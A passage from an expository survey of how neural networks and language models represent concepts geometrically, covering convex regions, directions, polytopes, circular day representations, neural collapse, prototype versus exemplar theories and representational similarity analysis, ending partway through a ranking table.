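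Jensen also reports that a pretrained model's convexity can predict how well it will perform after fine-tuning. The correlations don't support this directly, because they compare classes, not models. Someone choosing between two pretrained models would need to know whether the one with higher average convexity usually performs better after fine-tuning.

### Cutting layers from speech models

Dorszewski, Tětková and Hansen used convexity to decide how many layers of a speech model to keep. They computed the graph score at each layer of the pretrained model, deleted every layer after the one where the score peaked or levelled off, and fine-tuned the rest. They did this for two tasks, recognising 35 spoken words and identifying 388 speakers.

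| | Words | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Layers kept in 12-layer models | 8 | 2 |
| Layers kept in 24-layer models | 15 | 4 |
| Reduction in parameters | 22% and 32% | 67% and 76% |
| Average change in accuracy | −0.25% | +1.2% |
| Average change in the time to process a recording | −26% | −59% |

The average for speakers leaves out one model that reached only 69.6% accuracy with all its layers and 96.4% with some removed. The shortened models also had higher learning rates, so each training step changed their weights more. Some of the improvement may come from the higher learning rates rather than from the missing layers.

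These large savings don't show that convexity is a good guide to where to cut. For words, the researchers also tried cutting the four 12-layer models at every second layer. Convexity peaked at layer 10 in three of them, but two of those three did best with 8 layers. Accuracy was 96% to 98% even with 4 or 6 layers, so the exact choice made little difference. The method also chose the same cut for every model of a given size, so a fixed rule to keep 8 of 12 layers for words and 2 of 12 for speakers would have produced the same shortened models.

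## What shapes do concepts take in language models?

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. At each layer, it has a representation of every token that depends on the preceding words. Tětková and colleagues measured the convexity of text topics in the network RoBERTa, but most research on language models starts by treating a concept as a direction in representation space rather than a region.

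### Directions and regions

This idea, the linear representation hypothesis, goes back to early word embeddings, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which each concept lies along a single line and every representation is the sum of a few such concepts.

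A direction can rank points by how strongly they fit a concept, but it doesn't set the concept's boundary. Suppose the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) stands for "animal", and a point x counts as more of an animal the higher x·d is. The point (1, 2) scores 2.2 and (10, 20) scores 22, and no point is too far out to be an animal. Adding a threshold, such as x·d ≥ 2, turns the direction into a half-space, a region that is convex but, like the concept "hot", has no centre.

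If a flat boundary separates the animals in a sample from everything else, then no other item in the sample lies between two animals. This is some evidence of convexity, but weak when the sample is small, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any few hundred points from any others.

### Directions as quality dimensions

A direction is more like one of Gärdenfors's quality dimensions than like a concept. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions for 32 scales, such as soft–hard, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. They measured how far 360 words lie along each direction in two Llama models. The words' positions correlated with people's average ratings on every scale, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

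Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, derive a dimension such as sweetness from a description. They take the model's representation of "a very sweet food" and score each food by the dot product of its representation with that one. They tested this against human ratings of 590 foods on six taste dimensions, checking how often the model ranked two foods in the same order as people did.

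An unmodified Llama 3 model averaged 53.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing, because the descriptions lay in a different part of the space from the foods. Kumar and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to bring descriptions and examples together, using 123 properties such as "long river", each with seven examples. Accuracy rose to 72.4%. Adding human ratings of rocks, smells and music to the training data raised it only slightly, to about 73%. That version scored 79% on saltiness and 61% on bitterness.

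The scores also reflect how sweet a food is, not just how it ranks among other foods. Across all 590 foods, predicted sweetness had a correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings and explained about 57% of their variation. The model overestimated the sweetness of coffee with sugar and underestimated that of cola.

The method needed fine-tuning, so it shows that a language model contains information about taste, but not that the model's original space is laid out along human dimensions. The recovered space would be suitable for testing whether concepts are convex, because nobody chose its axes to make a particular concept convex. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, or check whether distances in the space match human similarity judgments.

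### Polytopes with members at the corners

The method of opposites does not work for "animal", which has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore represent such a concept by a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. They work with the model's last step, which scores each possible next token by the dot product of the text's representation and a fixed output vector for that token. In theory, the vector for "animal" has the same dot product with the output vector of every animal word, and a dot product of zero with the output vectors of all other words.

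A category with several members, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, then becomes a polytope. Park and colleagues define it as the convex hull of the members' vectors, so every corner is the vector of a member. In the simplest case the polytope is a simplex, which has one more corner than dimensions, like a triangle or a tetrahedron. The theory also predicts that the step from a broad concept to a narrower one is at right angles to the broad concept's vector. For example, if "animal" is (2, 0, 0) and "mammal" is (2, 1, 0), the step between them is (0, 1, 0), whose dot product with "animal" is zero. Park and colleagues tested the theory in the Gemma model on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

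A convex hull is convex by construction, so the polytopes are not evidence that concepts are convex. Even the vectors for unrelated words such as "tulip", "tax" and "Tuesday" have a triangle as their hull, which is convex. A test of convexity would check whether things outside a category fall inside its hull, as Douven did with bowls and vases.

Even that test would be too easy to pass here. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that categories made of random objects also form polytopes, and that animal categories do so even with random, untrained output vectors. In the 2,048 dimensions of this Gemma model, a random vector has practically no chance of landing inside a triangle or tetrahedron. Random vectors are also nearly at right angles to each other, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

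In reply, Kiho Park shuffled the output vectors among the words. Right angles still appeared, because the words in the narrower concept are also in the broader one. But when he estimated the two concepts' vectors from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors and remained for the original ones, so the right angles reflect something the model has learned. He wrote that the polytopes follow from giving each concept's vector a length.

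*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces this hierarchy to how often words appear near each other in text. In embeddings trained only on these statistics, the directions of greatest variation separate broad groups first, then narrower ones. The same pattern appears in large language models and does not require exact right angles.

### Half-spaces and local regions

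*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines a concept by its attributes instead of its members. Each attribute is a direction with a threshold, which together define a half-space. "Bird" might be the intersection of "has feathers", "lays eggs" and "can fly", and "eagle" might add "can hunt". A narrower concept has more attributes and so a smaller region. Every region is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces.

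Combining two concepts with "and" intersects their regions. "Or" is harder, because a union of convex regions may not be convex. Xiong replaces the union with the smallest concept that includes both regions. If "flies" and "has feathers" are the only two attributes, the smallest concept that includes everything that flies and everything that has feathers is the whole space.

Xiong tested the hypothesis on animals, plants, food, events and cognition, using WordNet's hierarchy and attributes generated by GPT-4o, and found evidence for it in the five domains taken together. The tests can fail, because words may fall on the wrong side of a half-space's boundary or the half-spaces may produce the wrong hierarchy. But the tests represent each concept by its average position along the attribute directions and do not examine the points between its members, so they are stronger evidence for flat boundaries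 than for convex regions.

Other researchers let the data determine where the regions are. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe a model's representations as a collection of Gaussian clouds, which are densest at the centre and thin out at different rates in different directions. A representation x in cloud k is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the cloud's centre, the columns of Wₖ are the ten main directions in which the cloud varies, and z specifies how far x lies along each.

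They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 clouds at a time to 100 million representations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some clouds were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered broad themes such as films. With more clouds, most became narrow in Gemma but stayed broad in Llama. Moving a representation towards a cloud's centre usually changed the model's output more successfully than a standard method based on directions, typically scoring about twice as high.

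The points where a Gaussian's density exceeds a given value always form a convex set, even if the Gaussian was fitted to a banana-shaped cluster, so this convexity comes from the choice of Gaussians. If each point is instead assigned to its most probable Gaussian, the resulting regions may not be convex. For example, suppose two Gaussians on a line have equal weights, are both centred at 0, and have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The narrow one is more probable between about −1.57 and 1.57, and the broad one is more probable on both sides, so the broad one's region is in two pieces. Shafran and colleagues also found that complex concepts, such as emotions, usually span several neighbouring Gaussians, whose combined region may not be convex.

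### Days on a circle

Engels and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle rather than along a single line. Days and months also form circles in Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why the months form a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, so December is related to January much as January is to February. They prove that word embeddings trained on statistics with this symmetry produce this circle. The circle remains even after they remove every sentence that mentions two months.

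A concept whose examples lie on a circle can be non-convex. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a point counts as a day of the week if it is between 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre. The path along the circle from one day to another stays at a distance of 1, so it never leaves this region. The straight line between two non-adjacent days does leave it, because the line's midpoint is less than 0.8 from the centre.

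| Pair | Midpoint's distance from the centre | Does the midpoint count as a day? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.90 | Yes |
| Monday and Wednesday | 0.62 | No |
| Monday and Thursday | 0.22 | No |

The concept "day of the week" is not convex here, but the concept of a single day, such as "Tuesday", can be. If each point belongs to the nearest day, the regions are seven convex wedges that meet at the centre. The circle also need not contradict Gärdenfors, who treats hue as a circle. If "between" means along the circle, the whole ring contains every point between its members and is therefore convex.

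Whether the inside of the ring falls outside the concept depends on what the model does with points there. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the model's representation with points on a path from one day to another and recording its answers. The Euclidean convexity score uses points between two images in a similar way. The most probable answer moved through the days in order along a curve fitted through them, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line.

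They found the same contrast for months, letters and ages. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens together sometimes became more probable than any single member of the category. This is the most direct evidence here against straight-line convexity, but it is not conclusive. If each of the seven days had a probability of 10% and all other tokens together had 30%, the model would still give a day 70% of the time.

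Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how much the model's answers differed between each pair of items. Distances along the curve matched these differences better than straight-line distances did.

| Concept | Correlation along the curve | Correlation along straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

### Is the circle continuous?

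A smooth curve can pass through a model's representations of the seven days of the week even if the model never uses the points between them. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's representation towards that of the previous day, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that these shifts are at most 6.3° for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", cause similar shifts. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

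They also moved the representation around the circle at an early layer, where later layers still had to process it. The model's behaviour then changed in steps, with little change near each day's position and rapid change between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes because they intervened close to the output.

We would expect these steps if each day had its own region with a boundary on either side. However, Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably mark where natural representations lie. Days are also discrete, so the result may not extend to colours or temperatures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that the output changes smoothly along curves for those concepts.

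Some representations also fall inside the ring. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. It was 21% to 27% closer to the centre when the sentence gave both days equal weight than when it indicated a single day. Points inside the ring may therefore relate to days as greyish colours relate to pure hues, which would make "day of the week" closer to convex than the ring alone suggests.

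### How well do these shapes capture a concept?

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of finding a concept's shape, using four language models and six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They fitted a shape to a model's representations, picked random points from it, and moved the model's representation towards each point while the model answered an unrelated request. Another language model scored whether the text mentioned the concept, read fluently and still answered the request. A fourth score measured how many different members of the concept came up. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of these four, so a shape that produces only dogs scores poorly for "animal".

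In the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, the average scores over all the concepts tested were as follows.

| Shape | Score |
|---|---|
| Single direction (two methods) | 0.68 and 1.04 |
| Gaussian cloud from the method of Shafran and colleagues | 1.40 |
| Round cloud around the concept's average | 1.39 |
| Flat subspace through the concept's average (five methods) | 1.54 to 1.59 |

Much of the flat subspaces' advantage came from passing through the concept's average. When Appapogu and colleagues made them pass through the origin instead, the scores fell in all four models. A round cloud with no preferred directions did almost as well as the subspaces in Gemma 3 1B, but much worse in the other models, so the directions also mattered in those models.

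The researchers also tested the curve of Wurgaft and colleagues on days of the week. In Gemma 3 27B, the curve scored 1.93 and the flat subspaces scored 1.76 to 1.84. In Llama 3.1 8B, the curve scored 1.71 and the subspaces scored 1.75 to 1.81. Asking the model to mention a day scored 1.87 in Gemma and 1.86 in Llama.

The good results for flat subspaces are indirect evidence for convexity. The random points cluster around the average of the days, which is inside the ring. If that area lay outside the concept, the subspaces should have done much worse than the curve. But each intervention moves the representation only part of the way to the chosen point, so the model may never have processed a point from deep inside the ring.

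### Concepts that move with their context

A word's representation differs from sentence to sentence, so even a concept with only one name is a cloud of points. Gupta and colleagues examined the days of the week in 32,799 excerpts from web pages. In the plane of the circle, the points for a single day were typically 0.65 radii from their average, while the averages of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

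Most of this spread came from shifts that all seven days share. The researchers ended every excerpt with each day in turn, then subtracted the average of the excerpt's seven representations from each one. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. A shift keeps convex regions convex, but it can put Monday in one context where Tuesday is in another. A convexity score that pools many contexts could therefore be low even if the days form convex regions within each context.

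A more varied set of words does not move together in this way. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared the representations of about 1,000 words in a neutral phrase with their representations in other phrases, such as those about their sensory properties or a typical situation. No single direction explained more than 15% of the variation in how the words moved. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and more concrete words tended to deviate less from the typical direction (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41).

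Uneven movement can change whether a concept is convex. If two dogs are at 1 and 3 on a line and a toy is at 5, a context that moves only the toy to 2 puts it between the dogs. Hu and colleagues did not measure convexity, so it is unclear how often this happens. They did find that a pattern fitted to some words in one model predicted how other words would move in another model, significantly better than chance.

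## Are concept regions centred on prototypes?

The final linear layer of a classifier gives every class a convex region, whatever the layer's weights, but that region need not have a typical example at its centre. Its boundaries with other classes determine the region, and training can place those boundaries well without putting typical examples in the middle.

### The centres in a linear classifier

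A linear classifier gives class k the score wₖ·x + bₖ and picks the class with the highest score. We can rewrite this as a choice of the nearest centre. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖x − wₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 wₖ·x + ‖wₖ‖²

and rearranging gives

wₖ·x + bₖ = ½‖x‖² − ½(‖x − wₖ‖² − ‖wₖ‖² − 2bₖ)

Since ½‖x‖² is the same for every class, the class with the highest score is the one with the smallest value of

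‖x − wₖ‖² − (‖wₖ‖² + 2bₖ)

This is the squared distance from x to the point wₖ, minus an offset for the class. The regions therefore form the kind of weighted Voronoi diagram that Kleiner and colleagues call a power diagram, with the points wₖ as its sites. If all the offsets are equal, the regions are ordinary Voronoi cells and each site lies inside its own cell. Otherwise, a site can lie in another class's cell.

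Suppose a last layer has a single number, x, and three classes.

| Class | w | b | Offset, w² + 2b | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | x < 2 |
| Dog | 1 | −2 | −3 | 2 < x < 5 |
| Wolf | 3 | −12 | −15 | x > 5 |

The dog site, at 1, is in the cat region, and the wolf site, at 3, is in the dog region. An input at 3 is exactly on the wolf site, but its value is 0 + 15 = 15 for wolf and 4 + 3 = 7 for dog, so the network classifies it as a dog.

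The network's behaviour also doesn't determine where the sites are. If we add 10 to all three weights, every score for an input x rises by 10x. Each input keeps the same class and probabilities, but the sites are now at 10, 11 and 13, all in the wolf region. So we can't assume that a class's weights describe a prototype.

The network's confidence doesn't peak at a prototype either. If the average wolf is at x = 7, the network is still more confident about an input at x = 20, because the probability of "wolf" keeps rising as x increases. To find out whether a region has a prototype at its centre, researchers have to look at where the examples lie.

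### Neural collapse

Long training can make the class averages act as prototypes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks had learned to classify practically every training image correctly. At that point the number of errors can't fall much further, but the training loss can, because it also depends on how much probability each correct class receives. In this late phase, four things happen in the last layer:

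- The images of each class gather around their class mean, until their spread is negligible compared with the distances between classes.
- The class means become equally far from the overall mean and equally far from one another. Three of them form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
- Each class's weight vector comes to point from the overall mean towards the class mean.
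- The network's choice comes to match that of a simpler rule, which picks the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. The last change follows from the others. Let mₖ be the mean of class k and z an input, both measured from the overall mean. If the weights are αmₖ, with α positive, and the constants are the same for every class, the network picks the class with the largest mₖ·z. When the class means are equally far from the overall mean, this is also the class with the nearest mean, because the other terms of the squared distance, ‖z‖² and ‖mₖ‖², are the same for every class. The offsets in the weighted Voronoi diagram are then equal.

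Papyan and colleagues also compared the network's answers on test images with the nearest-mean rule, and the share of images on which the two disagreed fell towards zero during training. This is good evidence that class averages can serve as prototypes in a trained classifier.

However, complete collapse would remove the differences in typicality that prototypes were meant to explain, because every dog would be at the same point and none would be more typical than another. The distances between concepts would not reflect their similarity either, because a dog would be as far from a cat as from a lorry.

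### What collapse leaves out

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) measured collapse separately on training and test images. The measure was the average squared distance between images and their class mean, divided by the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean. This ratio came close to zero for training images in many cases, but it never became negligible for test images.

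This is consistent with the result about the nearest-mean rule, because a new image of a dog can be far from the dog mean and still be closer to it than to any other class mean. So on new images, classes can keep both a central prototype and a range of more and less typical members.

Collapse is also weak evidence that a class is a natural concept. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, relabelled CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one version they merged the classes into five odd pairs, such as "aeroplane or dog" and "cat or ship". In another they split each class at random into two. In both versions, the representations at some point formed ten clusters matching the original classes, and later collapsed into five or twenty clusters matching the new labels.

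So a network can learn a single centre for "aeroplane or dog", and separate centres for two random halves of the dogs. Gärdenfors meant his theory to exclude such concepts, but late in training they have the same geometry as natural concepts.

Yang and colleagues found traces of the original ten classes inside the five collapsed clusters, each of which contained two smaller clusters. They separated these smaller clusters with a method that used no labels, then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting groups. The classifier reached 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about as high as the same kind of network normally achieves when trained on all ten labels.

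This would have been impossible if new images had also collapsed completely. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five. If every image ended up at one of two points, a later classifier could name only one kind correctly at each point, so its accuracy could not exceed 20%.

They also tested real networks, which they first trained to tell animals from objects, or odd digits from even ones, and then fine-tuned on the individual classes. Versions from later in the first stage of training had collapsed more and tended to do worse after fine-tuning. Collapse may not be the cause, because these versions had also trained longer on the first task.

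Many networks don't meet the conditions for collapse. According to *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) often keeps a network from classifying every training image correctly. If some classes have too few examples, several of them can collapse to the same point, so these rare concepts don't have their own prototypes. Earlier layers often collapse to some degree, usually more so towards the output, but this varies between network designs. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice.

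Besides measuring the spread within classes, researchers need to check whether the network's decisions agree with the nearest-mean rule. *CÆNL* (2026) points out that a low ratio shows only that the classes are compact.

Language models are further from the ideal case. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) treated each possible next token as a class and trained small models of up to 205 million parameters on children's stories. The models had 29,233 classes but at most 1,024 dimensions, so the class means could not all be equally far apart. Some tokens were also much more common than others, and the same text could continue in different ways. For example, over half of the stories began with "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of those continued with a comma.

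The class means did not line up with the classifier's weights, even in larger models. But the models' predictions matched the nearest-mean rule's far more often than chance, and this agreement generally rose with model size and training. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, agreement explained about 49% of the variation in how well they predicted new text. Because a class here is a set of contexts that lead to the same token, these results don't show whether a concept such as "bird" has a prototype.

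### Learning a concept from a few averages

*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) describes a learner that averages a few examples of each of two concepts and assigns a new item to the nearer average. According to the paper, concepts can be learned this way if their examples occupy tightly bounded regions of a neural space. Class means are useful for learning new concepts only if the average of a few examples is close enough to the average of all of them.

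The error depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) set out in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*. It takes into account the distance between the concepts' centres, the sizes of the two clouds of examples, the number of dimensions in which they vary, and the overlap between those dimensions. If the clouds are the same size and vary in directions unrelated to each other and to the line between their centres, the ratio is approximately

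SNR = ½ S √(Dm)

where S is the squared distance between the centres divided by the squared radius of a cloud, D is the number of dimensions in which each cloud varies, and m is the number of examples. The error rate is roughly the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds this ratio.

| S | Dimensions, D | Examples, m | SNR | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 0.71 | 24% |
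| 0.2 | 50 | 5 | 1.58 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 25 | 1.58 | 6% |

Here the clouds overlap heavily, because their centres are less than half a radius apart, but five examples are enough in 50 dimensions. If the overall spread is fixed, adding dimensions reduces the variation in each direction, and the random errors in different directions tend to cancel. Prototypes can therefore work well for concepts that are neither compact nor well separated in the everyday sense.

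Prototypes can't distinguish two classes whose centres coincide. Suppose a learner has to tell numbers far from zero, such as −2 and 2, from numbers near zero, such as −0.5 and 0.5. Both classes average 0, so every number is equally far from both averages. The first layer of the tiny network described earlier separates the averages. It represents the far numbers as (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1), and the near ones as (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), which average (0.25, 0.25). Each of the four points is now closer to its own class's average. No input can produce (1, 1), the prototype of "far", which is consistent with Gärdenfors's view that a prototype need not exist.

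Training produces spaces in which many real objects can be classified from a few examples. The review *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes tests on pairs of unfamiliar animals, such as coatis and numbats. Classification from a few examples was highly accurate in the space of a pretrained image network, but not in the space of an untrained network or of raw pixels.

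Brains and networks may achieve this in different ways. St-Yves and colleagues found in brain scans that differences in accuracy between areas of the human visual cortex came from the distance between concept centres. Differences between the layers of most networks came mainly from the number of dimensions.

### Prototypes and remembered examples in human categories

People may not use prototypes even if a network can. In exemplar models, people compare a new item with many remembered cases rather than with a prototype. Laboratory studies mostly favoured these models, but the studies used simple artificial items that varied in only a few respects.

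*Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) compared the two theories on photographs. The researchers collected 511,400 judgments from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs into the dataset's ten classes. The photographs are so small that people disagreed about some of them, and the researchers wanted to predict how often people chose each class.

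They represented the photographs in five ways, including raw pixels and the last layers of two image classifiers. The prototype models compared each photograph with the average of each class, and the exemplar models compared it with all of the class's members. Both turned the similarities S₁, S₂, … into probabilities with the same rule:

p(class i) = Sᵢᵞ / (S₁ᵞ + S₂ᵞ + … + S₁₀ᵞ)

where a larger γ makes the choices more decisive.

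How well a model predicted people's choices depended much more on the representation it used than on whether it was a prototype or an exemplar model. Models that used the classifiers' representations predicted well, and the best prototype and exemplar models did about equally well. When people disagreed about a photograph, the best models of both kinds predicted their choices better than the classifier's own probabilities did.

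These results show that prototypes can be enough in a space with many dimensions, but not that people use them. Battleday and colleagues note that the classifiers had learned representations in which flat boundaries separate the classes, which suits prototype models. However, prototype models also performed as well as exemplar models on raw pixels, which nobody had optimised for flat boundaries. In simulations with complicated categories, exemplar models had a clear advantage when there were few dimensions but not when there were many. Photographs may therefore be a poor way to tell the two theories apart.

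One of the successful prototype models is also relevant to the dispute between Gärdenfors and Hernández-Conde. It gave each class its own scale for measuring distance along each dimension, so a difference counted for less in a class whose members vary widely. If dogs vary twice as much as foxes, this gives the same rule that split the dogs' region in two in the earlier example. Gärdenfors knew of no psychological data for that rule. The results of Battleday and colleagues give such rules only a little support, because a model that used the same scales for every class, and so had convex regions, also did about as well as the exemplar models.

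### Predicting which examples people find typical

Typicality is a more direct test, because the theories predict different members of a category to be the most typical. In a prototype model, typicality is highest at the category's average. In an exemplar model, it is highest where many other members are nearby. If typicality instead depends on a linear classifier's score, it rises with distance from the boundary, so extreme members, such as the wolf at 20 above, count as more typical than average ones.

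Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, compared all three theories. They used data from an earlier experiment in which people saw five images of the same category and chose the most and least typical. At least 30 people judged each set, and Inbar and Golan kept 785 categories in which all five images clearly belonged. They combined each theory with the representations of five image transformers, which gave 15 models.

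A random guess at both the most typical and the least typical of five images is right 5% of the time, because there are 20 possible answers. The best model, which used prototypes in the space of a network trained to classify images, was right 15.3% of the time. The noise ceiling, or best possible score, was 32.75%, so the model covered a little over a third of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. It was not significantly better than every other model.

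The linear classifiers were the most accurate of the three at assigning images to categories, but they were not the best at predicting typicality. A model can identify dogs accurately without matching people's judgments of how typical each dog is.

The 15 models scored similarly even though they make different predictions. Inbar and Golan showed this by generating artificial judgments from each model in turn. Only the model that had generated the judgments reached the noise ceiling. More human judgments could therefore help to decide between the models. Inbar and Golan also adjusted the importance of each feature to fit people's choices, but the improvement did not carry over to new images, perhaps because there was only one set of five images per category.

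*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models' word embeddings with typicality ratings from classic psychology experiments. The embeddings formed groups that broadly matched human categories. However, the similarity between a word and its category name was only modestly related to the typicality ratings. For example, "robin" was not reliably closer than "penguin" to "bird", even though people rate robins as more typical birds.

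This is weaker evidence against prototypes than it seems, because a category's name may not be at the centre of its members. Kumar and colleagues found that in an unmodified Llama 3 model, phrases such as "a very sweet food" were in a different part of the space from the foods themselves. A more direct test of prototype theory would measure each word's distance from the average of the category's members.

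### Corners instead of centres

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that the reference points of a concept space are at its corners. The paper examines DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled photographs, which represents each patch of an image as a vector. Under the paper's Minkowski representation hypothesis, each vector is a sum of a few parts, and each part is a weighted average of extreme examples called archetypes. For example, a patch might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures.

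For example, suppose the animal archetypes are "rabbit" at (4, 0) and "dog" at (0, 0), and the colour archetypes are "brown" at (0, 3) and "white" at (0, 1). A patch that is three quarters rabbit, and half brown and half white, is at

(3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2)

All possible patches together fill a rectangle with corners at (0, 1), (4, 1), (4, 3) and (0, 3). This rectangle is the Minkowski sum of the two sets, which gives the hypothesis its name.

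If a patch counts as a rabbit when it is more than half rabbit, the horizontal coordinates of the rabbits run from 2 to 4. This region is convex and its middle is at 3, but the purest rabbits are at 4, on its edge. Closeness to an archetype has a maximum, unlike a linear classifier's score. A patch can't be more of a rabbit than the archetype, and moving a vector beyond 4 takes it out of the space of valid representations.

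According to the study, archetypes play the role of Gärdenfors's prototypes. But if the members of a concept such as "rabbit" are spread throughout its region, a prototype model would predict that people find average rabbits more typical than extreme ones, and an archetype model would predict the opposite. Inbar and Golan's comparison did not include archetypes.

Attention adds up weighted averages, which is one reason to expect such sums. DINOv2's training may also encourage them, because it requires the model to compare images and patches with two sets of 128,000 learned landmarks. The pattern may therefore not extend to models trained in other ways.

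The direct evidence is limited. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports three results, which it describes as preliminary:

- Straight lines between the vectors of two patches quickly moved away from other real vectors, while paths through a nearest-neighbour graph stayed close to them.
- Weighted averages of about ten archetypes per image reproduced the vectors of its patches at least as accurately as a sparse autoencoder, a method that rebuilds each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.
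- The archetypes fell into groups that tended to be active together, as they should if animals, colours and textures each have their own set.

The first result is hard to interpret. Paths through the graph have to stay close to real vectors because they step from one real vector to the next. The sum of convex sets is convex, so if the vectors filled the space that the hypothesis describes, straight lines between them should stay inside it. Those lines might move away from the data because the vectors fill only part of that space, or because the sample is sparse.

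The second result is stronger because the method required each archetype to be a weighted average of real vectors, so it couldn't place the corners far outside the data. But the archetypes were specific to each image, while the sparse autoencoder used one dictionary of 32,000 directions for all images. Ten archetypes that describe the patches of one photograph well may not correspond to concepts, such as "rabbit", that apply across photographs.

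Even if the hypothesis is true, we can't tell from a single layer's vectors which archetypes produced them. In the example above, we could move "rabbit" to (4, 1), "dog" to (0, 1), "brown" to (0, 2) and "white" to (0, 0), and the patches would fill the same rectangle. *Into the Rabbit Hull* shows that this ambiguity is general, and suggests using the attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possible archetypes.

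## How are a model's similarities compared with human judgments, and when does the score mislead?

Researchers compare a network's similarities with people's similarity judgments to find out whether the distances it puts between concepts are human-like. They use several scores, which can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Correlating two similarity matrices

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers compare two systems through their similarity matrices. They never have to match a unit in a network with anything in a person's mind. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, mention a 1970 study by Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman as an early comparison of this kind. The procedure has four steps:

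1. Choose a set of items, run each through the network, and record its vector at one layer.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of vectors. This gives the model's similarity matrix.
3. Build a second matrix for the same items from human judgments.
4. Take the numbers above the diagonal of each matrix and correlate the two lists. The numbers below the diagonal only repeat those above it, and the diagonal compares each item with itself.

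In the second step, researchers can use Euclidean distance, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, or the correlation between their coordinates. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), the most common choice is correlation distance, which is 1 minus that correlation. The fourth step often uses Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs:

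ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's rank in one matrix and its rank in the other.

Four items make six pairs. In the table, rank 1 is the most similar pair.

| Pair | People | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Dog and cat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat and wolf | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog and lorry | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
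| Cat and lorry | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
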